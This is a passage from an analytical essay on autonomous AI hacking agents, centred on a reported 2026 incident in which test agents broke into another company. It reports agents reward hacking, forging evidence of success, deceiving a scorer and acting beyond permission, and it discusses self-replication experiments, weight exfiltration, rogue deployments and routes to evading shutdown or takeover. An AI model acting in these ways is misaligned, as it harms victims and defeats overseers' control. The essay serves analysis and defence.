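### Whether the score is the end or a means

Part of the July attack resembled Højmark and colleagues' experiment, although nobody planned it. Hundreds of agents wrongly believed that the scorer was strict, so they held back flags that would have passed and attacked another company instead. An agent that cared only about doing the task as OpenAI meant it would have reported that the flaw it was assigned didn't work.

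This makes seeking a high score the best explanation for what most of the July agents did, though they may have wanted something else too. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current reward-seeking is probably terminal, meaning that the model wants reward for its own sake and isn't pleasing its overseers now in order to do something else later. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which discusses o3's reasoning late in training, is more cautious. Some readers had found o3 less worrying because it seemed to want only its reward, and the reply was "we can't tell what it is".

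The caution seems right, because the two kinds of model behave alike as long as a grader has power over them. If the grader lost that power, a model that wanted only approval would have nothing left to work toward and would be hard to predict, while a model that had sought approval to protect another aim could start pursuing that aim openly.

Real models may fit neither description neatly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several related motives, such as maximizing the reward for a whole task or only for a single action, and predicts that actual models will have blurred versions of them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehavior as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like an effort to perform well in training and tests. This fits the July transcripts, in which agents joined in because they might find something, with no clear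 idea of how Hugging Face would help them.

### How strong the evidence was before July

The most systematic review of the wider evidence is only slightly reassuring. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that might let an AI system escape its developers' control. They checked whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

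They rated the evidence for six properties "weakly plausible": strategic deception, reward hacking, agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and goal misgeneralization (learning an unintended goal). They called the evidence that AI systems can copy themselves "speculative" because the two available studies disagreed. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, "weakly implausible". They also rated loss of control overall "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

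These ratings hardly distinguish between the explanations for why an agent hacks unasked. There is some laboratory support for the agent seeking a high score, pursuing a stray aim or trying to survive, but the support for each is weak for similar reasons. No study rated well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The selection of studies also probably favors striking positive findings, since studies that find nothing attract less attention.

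The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and parts of it are already out of date. Its low rating for situational awareness is hard to defend now that Claude models have correctly identified Anthropic's simulations as simulations. Uuk and colleagues also said that nobody had confirmed reward hacking under natural conditions. The July agents did it against a real company's systems, in a test whose designers hadn't planned for it. That considerably strengthens the evidence for reward hacking but adds much less to the evidence for self-preservation, since some of those agents volunteered to be shut down.

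Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic evidence for the most dangerous properties may never exist, because no responsible researcher would create the conditions needed to get it. They add that weak evidence about current models doesn't refute the argument from instrumental convergence, which concerns agents that may be much more capable. Both points are fair, but they make the hypothesis hard to test, so they justify looking for more evidence without showing that the danger is already here.

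### A by-product, an attack without malice or a new kind of attacker

OpenAI describes the July attack as a "byproduct" of its models' attempts to solve the test, which is right about where the behavior came from. OpenAI's finding that its products' ordinary instructions could cut such break-ins more than a hundredfold also supports this explanation, because a strong unintended goal should be harder to suppress with a few sentences. But the agents forged evidence of having solved the test, so OpenAI's own term for the behavior, reward hacking, is more accurate than saying they were attempting to solve it.

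Speaking for Hugging Face, Adrien Carreira said the agent wasn't trying to break things. METR's account supports this, since it describes no agent that wanted to harm Hugging Face and at least one that took care not to damage the company's machines. The attack was still deliberate, because the agents recognized that they had no permission and went ahead anyway.

Others see early signs of a new kind of threat actor. OpenAI comes close to this view when it calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents "acting offensively without authorization". This is justified as a description of behavior. The group found its own target, divided up the work and carried on without a person directing it, so a defender should list it as a possible attacker as well as a tool that attackers use.

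Threat actors usually also have lasting purposes, and there is less evidence that these agents did. The group outlived many of its members through its written records. METR mentions a later set of agents that rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted its method of signing messages. The agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems on July 19 used material that earlier agents had left behind. Notes on a shared server can make a series of short-lived agents look like one persistent attacker, even if no agent has an aim that lasts beyond its own test.

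The assigned task therefore best explains the behavior of Andrew's assistant, which pursued nothing from the gym except what he had asked for, and a high score best explains that of most of the agents at Hugging Face. Some evidence suggests that training produced unintended habits, such as helping other agents and probing for access, but nobody has shown that any of these is an aim the agents would pursue without a task. The agents gathered resources to pass the test, and the record doesn't show them gathering any for use beyond it or trying to avoid shutdown.

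There may never be better evidence about those agents. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the research model and wouldn't let even its own researchers use it. That was a sensible precaution given what the model had done, but it also prevented the simplest experiment, which would be to withdraw the task mid-attack and see whether the agent stops.

### What an agent's reasons change for its victim

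A stolen password gives access to the same systems whatever the reason for the theft. If the agent at Marlowe Freight copies the customer database, it exposes the customers' details whether it needs them for a price table or plans to use them to rent computing power. Claude Opus 4.7 was only looking for a flag when it deleted a real company's records during one of Anthropic's tests.

An agent with a harmless task can do more immediate damage than one seeking resources. An agent trying to keep using Marlowe's servers has a reason to leave them running and avoid attention. But if an agent needs only the price table, and the quickest way to get it takes the booking site offline for a day, its task gives it no reason to choose another way.

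The reasons matter more for what happens next. An agent that broke in to fill a price table should stop when the table is complete, and its operator could have prevented the break-in by giving it a legitimate way to get the prices or permission to leave them out. An agent seeking resources would try to keep its access and might come back by another route, even after its task was completed or withdrawn.

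Marlowe's contractor can't tell which agent it is dealing with, because the logs record what the agent did but not why. Even if the market research firm came forward and explained, the agent could have left copied credentials or an open connection while doing its ordinary work, and another agent or a criminal could find them. The contractor has to cancel every credential the agent touched and search for any access it left, just as it would if the agent had meant to return.

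## Whether a hacking agent could keep itself running outside human control

The most serious version of the threat is an agent that nobody can switch off. Marlowe Freight's contractor can lock an agent out, but only someone who controls the computers the agent runs on can switch it off. When OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, their models never left OpenAI's machines. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, points out in *On the loose*, an essay on Hyperdimensional, that somebody could ultimately have walked up to the hardware and unplugged it.

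To keep running without its operator, an agent needs a model, computers to run the model, and money for anything it doesn't steal. It also has to stay hidden or spread so widely that nobody can remove every copy.

### A model to run on

An agent's model consists mostly of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's permission.

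Developers of the leading closed models guard their weights, and there is no public record of an agent stealing its own. Ball notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't copy their weights or look for replacement computers, which they would have done if they had been trying to survive a shutdown. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts how the agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems on July 19 gained administrator control of a computing cluster, but that is still far from running a model elsewhere.

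An agent could instead use somebody else's model through stolen access keys. The French-speaking hacktivist's agents ran this way for a month. But a provider can cancel a key as soon as it notices the theft, so an agent would have to keep stealing new ones.

An agent could keep itself running most easily on an open-weight model, and these are only some months behind closed models at hacking. An agent that began on a closed model could pass its instructions and notes to an open one and then stop running. Whether the two counted as the same agent would hardly matter to a victim. At OpenAI, written notes were enough for later agents to continue what earlier ones had started.

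### Models that copied themselves

Earlier experiments on self-copying gave the model access to the machine it was supposed to copy itself to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, told an agent to hack a server first. It then had to install a working copy of a model there, along with the software and instructions that made it an agent. Nobody helped it after the initial instructions. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

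The researchers tested four open-weight models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and six closed models. The closed models couldn't reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of the largest Qwen model instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | What it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
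| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
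| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Breaking into the target was easier than getting the copy to work. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target every time it tried but rarely got the copy working. Three months later, its successor usually got the copy working.

Counting refusals as failures would greatly lower some of these success rates. Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 77 of its 124 runs, would fall from 19% to 7%, and GPT-5.4 would fall from 33% to 15%. The lower rates are more relevant to an agent that nobody has tampered with. They are less reassuring if a person wants a model to spread, because that person could retrain an open-weight model not to refuse.

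Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, 9% of attempts from the first copy succeeded and 6% from the next, though in most of these runs the researchers restarted the agent between machines. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next attack. The researchers stopped it there. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but it is little evidence of how often one would succeed.

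The targets were very weak. Each had one easy flaw, none of a real company's layers of defense, and login details stored where a successful intruder would find them. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address, and every target had GPUs, the processors that language models need. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this kind of spread on the real internet is probably finding exposed, vulnerable machines with enough GPUs, and they didn't test whether the agent could do that.

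They also see extra barriers for an agent acting on its own initiative. An agent running on a leading closed model would have to steal or recreate the model's weights, then find much more hardware than the Qwen models need. It would also need a reason to try. They cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, although models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

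Uuk and colleagues called the evidence for self-copying speculative. That description is now too cautious for open-weight models on easy targets, but it still seems right for a leading closed model copying itself out of its developer's systems.

### Computers and money

Most hacked machines couldn't run a capable language model. Marlowe Freight's booking site, for example, runs on an ordinary server without GPUs. An agent could steal Marlowe's data or leave a small program on the server that contacts a model running elsewhere.

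Renting suitable machines is affordable for a person. By Air and colleagues' figures, a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, and the pair that the largest one needs costs $5 to $8. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so each copy would cost:

smaller models: about $9,000 to $18,000 a year

largest model: about $44,000 to $70,000 a year

Ball thinks running costs are the only limit on agents' spread that is inherent to AI. He expects some agents to do online gig work, competing with one another until the pay barely covers their computing costs. Crime could pay better, and he suggests agents might search stolen or public data for secrets they could use against people.

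The evidence that agents can support themselves is much thinner than the evidence that they can hack. When Claude Mythos 5 needed money for a phone number during one of Anthropic's tests, every method it tried failed. In the cybercrime cases Anthropic investigated, people still decided how to turn stolen data into money. Agents may well get better at making money, since businesses want agents that can sell things and pay bills. But an agent that has to earn $50 a day for each copy of itself has a harder task than one that has to find a single way into a network.

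An agent can avoid paying for computing power by stealing it, which is what the operator of the agent that Symantec caught intended. But the owner of a stolen GPU may notice that it is busy or that the electricity bill has gone up, so theft also makes the agent easier to find.

### When copies spread faster than people remove them

A group of agents can survive even if defenders keep finding its members. It grows if:

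attempts per copy before removal × chance that an attempt succeeds > 1

At the 6% success rate that Qwen3.5-122B's later copies achieved, each copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself:

1 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 17

Air and colleagues found that copying took 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt took an hour, a copy would need to last about 17 hours. Companies in Mandiant's investigations took a median of 14 days to notice an intruder, so agents could easily outpace defenders if the internet were full of machines as weak as the test targets.

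If instead only one attempt in a thousand succeeded against real machines, each new copy would take about 42 days, and defenders who removed copies after 14 days would remove them faster than the agent could replace them. Attacking several machines at once would shorten that time, but fewer vulnerable machines with GPUs would remain as the agent spread. Nobody has published a good estimate of the real success rate, the most important missing number in the argument about self-copying.

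The owner of a hacked machine has some chance of noticing a new copy of the agent, because the largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and keeps the machine's GPUs busy. The copy would be easier to notice at a haulage company than at an AI company, which moves files of that size all the time.

Agents might also run on infrastructure that has no single owner. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that run on decentralized computer networks and hold the cryptographic keys to their own funds. Nobody can easily override such an agent, because nobody has authority over the whole network. The agent would still need people to keep supplying the network with computers, and they would probably expect payment.

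### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, described a future system that could do most of this. It called this system a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. A HACCA could plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, as capably as a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency.

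According to IAPS, a HACCA operating independently would need to do five things:

- set up and maintain the machines it runs on;
- coordinate its copies;
- obtain computing power and money;
- avoid detection and shutdown;
- adapt and improve its abilities.

A person directing the system could do some of this work, such as renting servers or restoring the agents after a shutdown, but each action leaves evidence that investigators can follow. IAPS argues that operators who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to let agents do more for themselves. Spies and criminals might build an agent that can survive alone because they want one that nobody can trace back to them, even if they don't want it to escape.

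IAPS expects HACCAs to serve mainly as tools, first for governments and later for criminals. It considers a rogue scenario more speculative. In this scenario, operators lose control because the agent is misaligned, somebody sabotages it, or failures cascade through a group of agents. The agents then establish a population that gathers resources, evades shutdown and pursues aims that are hard to predict. IAPS thinks this is unlikely with early HACCAs, since they would have to support themselves and stay focused on their own objectives while several parties tried to stop them. But it warns that people may not anticipate when this changes.

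IAPS gave 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when HACCAs could become feasible, based on what it called a naive extrapolation of existing trends. It assumed that hacking ability doubles every eight months, but AISI later measured a doubling time of 4.7 months. The faster rate would shorten the wait by about 40% and move the range to between spring 2027 and the end of 2028. These dates are only for when agents could hack at this level, because the trend measures the length of technical tasks that models complete. It is very weak evidence of when an agent could earn enough to cover its costs or survive attempts to remove it.

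The July agents were surprisingly good at coordinating, one of the five abilities on the IAPS list, but they did not try to keep themselves running. IAPS called the attack a clear warning shot in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* and judged that more significant incidents were likely.

### Agents whose goal is to survive

*Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* is a November CNAS report by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. CNAS introduces it on its *Featured Reports* page (2026) by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed over the summer that agents had escaped containment during hacking tests.

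*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI, summarizes how the CNAS report classifies agents that run outside human control. CNAS calls such an agent "persistent" if it has a fixed goal that it could finish, and "sovereign" if it pursues its own survival indefinitely. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) describes the worry as being about "agents that never stop".

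CNAS defines a minimally sovereign agent as one that can keep its model running and change its own goals. A more developed one can also acquire resources, spread copies of itself, coordinate them, resist shutdown and improve itself. This definition is too strict to cover every dangerous agent, because an agent whose one fixed goal was to keep copying itself would be just as hard to get rid of.

The report's boldest forecast is that "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." The summer's escapes are good evidence that companies struggle to contain their agents, but weaker evidence for this forecast. Hermes describes the escapes as narrow episodes in which the agents had goals they could finish, and thinks the report's framing claims more than its evidence supports. The known facts about the attack on Hugging Face support that view, since the agents stopped pursuing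 the attack when it no longer helped with their test.

### Releasing agents on purpose

Someone could deliberately release an agent, so it wouldn't need to escape. Ball writes that he has met people, some of them well-resourced, who told him they intend to release groups of self-sustaining agents. Some see it as performance art, while others are convinced that computation is only mathematics and so can never be unsafe.

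*Self-Sovereign Agent*, by the computer scientist Dawn Song and co-authors, suggests that the creators might also want the agent to earn money for them, or might release it as an open-ended experiment in the spirit of Bitcoin or the free-software project GNU. If they later lost interest or disappeared, the agent could keep running by buying the computing power it needed.

Someone who deliberately releases an agent removes many of the obstacles that an escaped agent would face. They can choose an open-weight model, pay the first months' bills and open accounts in a real name. They can also tell the agent to survive. It could then resist being switched off because survival is its assigned task, even without instrumental convergence or a training accident. As in an ordinary cyberattack, a person set the final goal, but that person may no longer be able to withdraw it.

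Ball names nobody, so readers have only his word for these plans, and announcing a plan is much easier than building a working agent. But the claim is plausible, since one person would be enough to carry out such a plan, and Robert Morris released a worm in 1988 without meaning any harm.

Ball goes further and calls self-sustaining agents inevitable. His best argument is that nobody can impose safe training methods on every AI company. This makes it very likely that somebody will eventually release such an agent, but it doesn't mean that many will last. Ball says there could be comparatively few if operating independently turns out to be unprofitable. He also doesn't think they would all be dangerous. An agent could pay for its own computing by doing lawful work, and he would call it rogue only if it did harm or broke the law. The hacking agents in this scenario are the ones that can make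 more money from crime than from lawful work.

### An agent that never leaves

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the July attack for METR and Redwood Research, is more worried about agents that stay inside an AI company's own systems and run there without its knowledge or approval. A group of agents running this way is called a *rogue deployment*. The company would already be supplying the weights, hardware and electricity, so the agents would only have to avoid being found.

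In a personal post in late August, quoted by Platformer, Cotra wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was comparing the attack with the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. Before the investigation, Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, and was surprised to find that more than a thousand had worked together and falsified their records.

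The figure is a measure of distance, not a 50% chance of a takeover. Cotra thinks that after another jump of similar size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents could be motivated to maintain a hidden rogue deployment. She expects leading agents to be *capable* of establishing one within six months, by about the end of February 2027. A takeover would come later, if at all. The hidden agents would first have to weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as the company trained them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, until the agents controlled how it built its next systems. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the agents could seize power.

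METR had assessed the first step earlier in the year and concluded that, by February and March 2026, agents inside leading AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity for a minimal rogue deployment, according to BestHub's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?* But METR thought such a deployment would probably fail once people investigated it or tried to shut it down. The agents couldn't reliably hide large-scale tampering with logs, and METR saw no sign that they had a long-term goal of gaining power.

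Part of that assessment is already out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra can now take over AISI's Zero Energy network from the inside. But nobody was defending that network. Cotra's forecast depends mostly on whether an agent can evade detection, and GPT-6 Astra, a closely related model, is still unreliable at that.

Other commentators drew much less alarming lessons from the July attack. The National Interest (2026) argued in early August that AI models "are not forces of nature". People at OpenAI had turned down the safety limits, designed the faulty test environment and given the agents the tool that led them to the internet, and each of these decisions was preventable. This is right about the July attack, which a more careful company could have avoided. The argument is less reassuring about future attacks, because some of the people making such decisions may want their agents to escape.

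In July, Willison had passed on another reason for caution, from a commentary by Martin Alderson. Hugging Face runs models and code from strangers as part of its business, so it offers an intruder many more openings than most companies do. A successful attack there is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how agents would do elsewhere. This is a good reason not to treat the attack as typical, but it hardly affects Cotra's scenario, in which the agents attack the AI company they already work for.

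One reader who replied to Cotra objected more directly that the agents may only have been trying very hard to complete a task, and that they talked to each other and deceived the scorer because it helped them do so. The transcripts largely support that reading, which weakens the claim that the agents were halfway to a takeover. An agent that wants to pass a test has little reason to spend months building a hidden base. It would need aims that outlast the test, and the change from wanting to pass a test to having such aims could be much larger than all the progress toward a takeover so far. But an agent could have a task that lasts months, and developers are working to make that possible.

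Cotra's forecast will also be hard to check. The July agents concentrated on fooling an automated scorer and took little care to hide from people. More careful agents might leave nothing for investigators to find, which is why the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* has the headline quotation "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Verma (2026) similarly argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do. If February 2027 passes without news of a rogue deployment, that will count against Cotra's forecast only to the extent that AI companies can show they would have noticed one.

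## How much harm such attacks could do, and what would limit it

The attack on Hugging Face exposed private data and caused two companies a great deal of work, but it didn't cut off anyone's electricity or medical care. A catastrophe would be far worse. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, follow the legal scholar Richard Posner in defining a catastrophe as an event of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses. Posner's example from the lower end of the scale is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 220,000 people. No cyberattack has come close to causing losses on that scale, and every published argument that one could do so depends on at least one step that nobody has yet seen happen.

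### Turning an outage into lasting damage

When Axios asked security experts about future attacks, several pointed to water and electricity companies. Leon Panetta, a former US defense secretary, worries that AI will help adversaries get into these companies' systems faster and cut the power, and perhaps disable the backups needed for a quick recovery. The backups matter most, because people can usually cope with a short outage. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within about six hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand.

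Outages in published scenarios are often short too. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a scenario in which China uses AI agents to attack the US, West Coast ports are disrupted for roughly three to five days while trains and planes keep running. That could matter a lot to an army shipping ammunition, but it isn't a catastrophe for the people who live there.

The argument therefore depends on outages that last for weeks. An attacker could cause one by breaking equipment that takes a long time to replace. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, showed that software can do this, but its makers had designed it for that plant. Alternatively, an attacker could hit more places than repair crews can reach:

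days to restore every site = (sites hit ÷ repair crews) × days per repair

Suppose a country has 100 repair crews and each crew needs two days to fix a site. If attackers hit 100 sites, all of them are working again after two days, but if they hit 2,000, the last one is down for 40 days, even though the damage at each site is no worse. Attackers used to lack the skilled people to break into 2,000 utilities at once, and agents could do that work instead.

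The evidence that agents could do this is weak. Mythos Preview has completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, but nobody was defending it. Real utilities also use many different kinds of equipment, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. There is better evidence that attackers already have access. CSIS points to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that got into American communications, energy, transportation and water systems, apparently to prepare to disrupt them during a crisis.

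The harm from an attack on a hospital or bank depends partly on how long recovery takes. The WannaCry worm led England's health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments in 2017, but hospitals were mostly back to normal within about a week. A bank can also survive being offline for a while. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls an investment bank that cut itself off from the internet for a week in January 2003 while it fixed the flaw a worm was exploiting. The damage would last much longer if attackers altered a bank's records and its backups, so that nobody could establish who owned what.

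Healey expects AI to bring back incidents like the one in 2003, in which widespread flaws matter more than stealthy intrusions. Disconnecting is a good defense against such incidents, but it would be much harder for a hospital or payment company today than it was for that bank.

### A military agent that its makers can't recall

A state could design a military agent to attack power stations, so such an attack wouldn't require an unintended goal. Dubber and Lazar expect states to build fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations, because threatening an enemy's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful form of coercion. An agent could also act as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates by itself if an attack kills a country's leaders or cuts the country off from the internet. This would appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons.

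An autonomous tank that goes out of control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but Dubber and Lazar argue that a cyber agent might not stop, because it could copy itself to other machines. They describe a network of copies that spreads pieces of the model across many computers and replaces any it loses, so defenders could never be sure they had removed it all.

Dubber and Lazar's argument depends on replication and on an agent's ability to plan a whole operation reliably. In 2025, they called planning the weakest part and considered reliable planning possible but unproven. Planning is much less of an obstacle now that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over an undefended network in a single run. Replication has worked in experiments, but only against very weak targets. The self-repairing network has the least support. They admit that splitting a model among distant machines makes it slow, and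 expect a well-funded state to need a few years to solve this.

Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent, though a state that had one would probably keep it secret. The closest precedent for an escape is the theft of hacking tools developed by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tools, and the makers of the WannaCry and NotPetya worms used one of them. Dubber and Lazar put the two worms' combined damage at more than $14 billion. So states can lose control of a cyberweapon, but an agent that escaped by itself, without people stealing it, would be new.

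The dead hand is the most worrying version, because it has to work when nobody can reach its makers. A state could design an ordinary military agent to stop unless its operators regularly told it to continue, but a dead hand can't have that safeguard because it may have to treat their silence as a reason to attack.

Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile for war by arguing that computer networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, because every packet of data carries labels in a standard format. This is only partly convincing, because an agent can learn from the labels where data is going, but not what will happen to a town's water if it closes a particular valve.

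They also doubt that a ban would work, because a state can't prove what its cyberweapons do without revealing the exploits, and that would make the exploits useless. Instead, they want governments to keep such agents away from proxy groups, and they want utilities to keep manual controls and paper records. Those precautions seem worthwhile even if no military agent ever escapes, since they would also help against ordinary hackers.

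### An unordered attack that looks like an enemy's

A minor attack could start a war if the victim blamed the wrong party. The experts Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA and US Cyber Command, said one reason is that states know the risks of attacking the US directly.

Suppose an agent at a Chinese AI company breaks into an American electricity company to finish a test. Investigators trace the attack to China and remember Volt Typhoon. The Chinese government truthfully denies ordering it, but Washington doesn't believe the denial. In the *Red Kraken* scenario, American leaders have to work out whether Beijing is sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking, but here it would be doing none of these.

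The first part of this story is plausible. EconoTimes' *Uncontrolled AI Cyberattacks Pose Threat to U.S. Security, Analysts Warn* describes *Preparing for AI as a Threat Actor*, a CNAS commentary of December 8, 2026, by Maria Dooling, Ben Hayum and Paul Scharre. The commentary cites reports that AI has escaped control at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot.

Most crucially, leaders would have to act before anyone corrected their mistake. In July, it took nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face to discover that the agents were OpenAI's, even though the two companies had every reason to cooperate. Governments usually take longer than nine days to respond to a cyberattack, which is reassuring. The US and Britain waited about eight months before publicly blaming Russia for NotPetya. But leaders would have less time to check during a crisis. The commentary also says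 that the US military recently came close to boarding a Chinese ship by mistake because of an inaccurate intelligence report written by AI. The incident didn't involve a cyberattack, but it suggests that a false report can nearly cause military action before somebody catches the error.

Better forensic work would help only partly. CNAS (2026) noted in February that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether novel AI capabilities were behind an attack. Even if it had one, it could learn that an agent carried out an attack without learning whether anyone had ordered it. The quickest correction would come from the company whose agent escaped, if it had noticed the escape and was willing to tell a rival government.

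### The case that ordinary defenses still work

Many security professionals think that talk of catastrophe skips too many steps. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), a September CyberScoop article, quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who takes the summer's break-ins seriously but rejects what he calls "magical thinking", in which AI can hack everything, therefore controls everything, and therefore kills everyone. He would rather see companies improve their defenses.

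Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break into so many machines, stay on them or escape the police. That criticism is fair, and published experiments don't supply the missing explanations. The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built took a week to reach about 20 machines. But agents could still do serious harm, including to hospitals, without controlling the whole internet.

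Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run in the wild, because they need what are effectively supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centers. This is a strong argument against copies hiding on home computers, but a weaker one against copies running in other people's data centers, many of which rent machines to strangers. An agent could also switch to a smaller open-weight model.

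Other skeptics stress how little the methods have changed. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by an analyst with more than a decade of experience studying attackers' systems, points out that criminals have bombarded the internet with automated attacks for decades. The analyst expects these attacks to continue and speed up, but not to end in a "cyber-apocalypse". CSIS cites CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, and adds that most of them relied on existing techniques. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's Cyber Division said at a conference covered by CIO Dive that what would have prevented yesterday's attacks will also prevent those of the next 18 months.

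In June, however, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defenses were only months away, according to Regan (2026) in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*.

OpenAI's report on the July attack says that the fundamentals of security "remain as vital as ever", and names least privilege, isolation and strong authentication. At Marlowe Freight, least privilege would mean that the booking site's software could look up prices but not copy the customer database. Isolation would put the site and the accounts department on separate networks. Strong authentication would require administrators to log in with something besides a password, such as a physical key. OpenAI hadn't fully followed this advice. Many of its research systems shared a login for the package store, and OpenAI removed that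 login only after agents had taken over the store.

OpenAI adds the condition that companies should never assume any single control is fully robust. They need several that work independently. Suppose Marlowe has three controls and each stops 90% of attempts. If they are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If one stolen password gets an intruder past all three, the share is 10%, a hundred times as high, and Marlowe's three controls protect it no better than one would.

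Even independent controls may not be enough. *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), from Georgetown University's CSET, summarizes an argument by CSET researcher Andrew Lohn that layered defenses can fail against attackers who adapt and operate at scale. Cooperating agents can get through one layer at a time and share what they learn. The layers still help if each one raises an alarm and someone responds before the agents reach the next.

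The skeptics are probably right that ordinary defenses would stop most attacks by today's agents, but their confidence that companies will have those defenses seems less justified. Dubber and Lazar note that experts have for years recommended separated networks and manual backups, but many operators still lack them because of the cost.

### Deterring an attacker with nothing to lose

States fear retaliation and criminals fear prison, but an agent can't be imprisoned, and a threat to switch it off will deter it only if staying on serves its aims. Some of the July agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs.

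Those agents did respond to one threat, which was that a strict scorer they imagined would fail them. This threat influenced them more than OpenAI's written rules did, but it also gave them a reason to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face couldn't have used such a threat itself because it didn't know what the agents wanted.

Punishment can still influence the people who build and run agents. A company will pay for better isolation if it expects an escape to cost it more, but this works only if victims can find out which company was responsible.

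Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. Police tracing the attack could have first reached one of the outside accounts that the agents had taken over, whose owners had attacked nobody. The trail then led to OpenAI, whose staff didn't know about the attack. Human hackers also hide behind other people's machines, but normally someone at the end of the trail knows what happened. Here, an investigator looking for a person with a motive might have ruled OpenAI out.

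### Legal responsibility without intent

Guilt under hacking laws generally depends on what a person knew or intended. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorized. The research firm that wanted a table of freight prices seems to meet neither requirement, because it never meant its agent to break into Marlowe. The published accounts give no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face, either. A court can't convict the agents themselves, even though some of them wrote that they had no permission.

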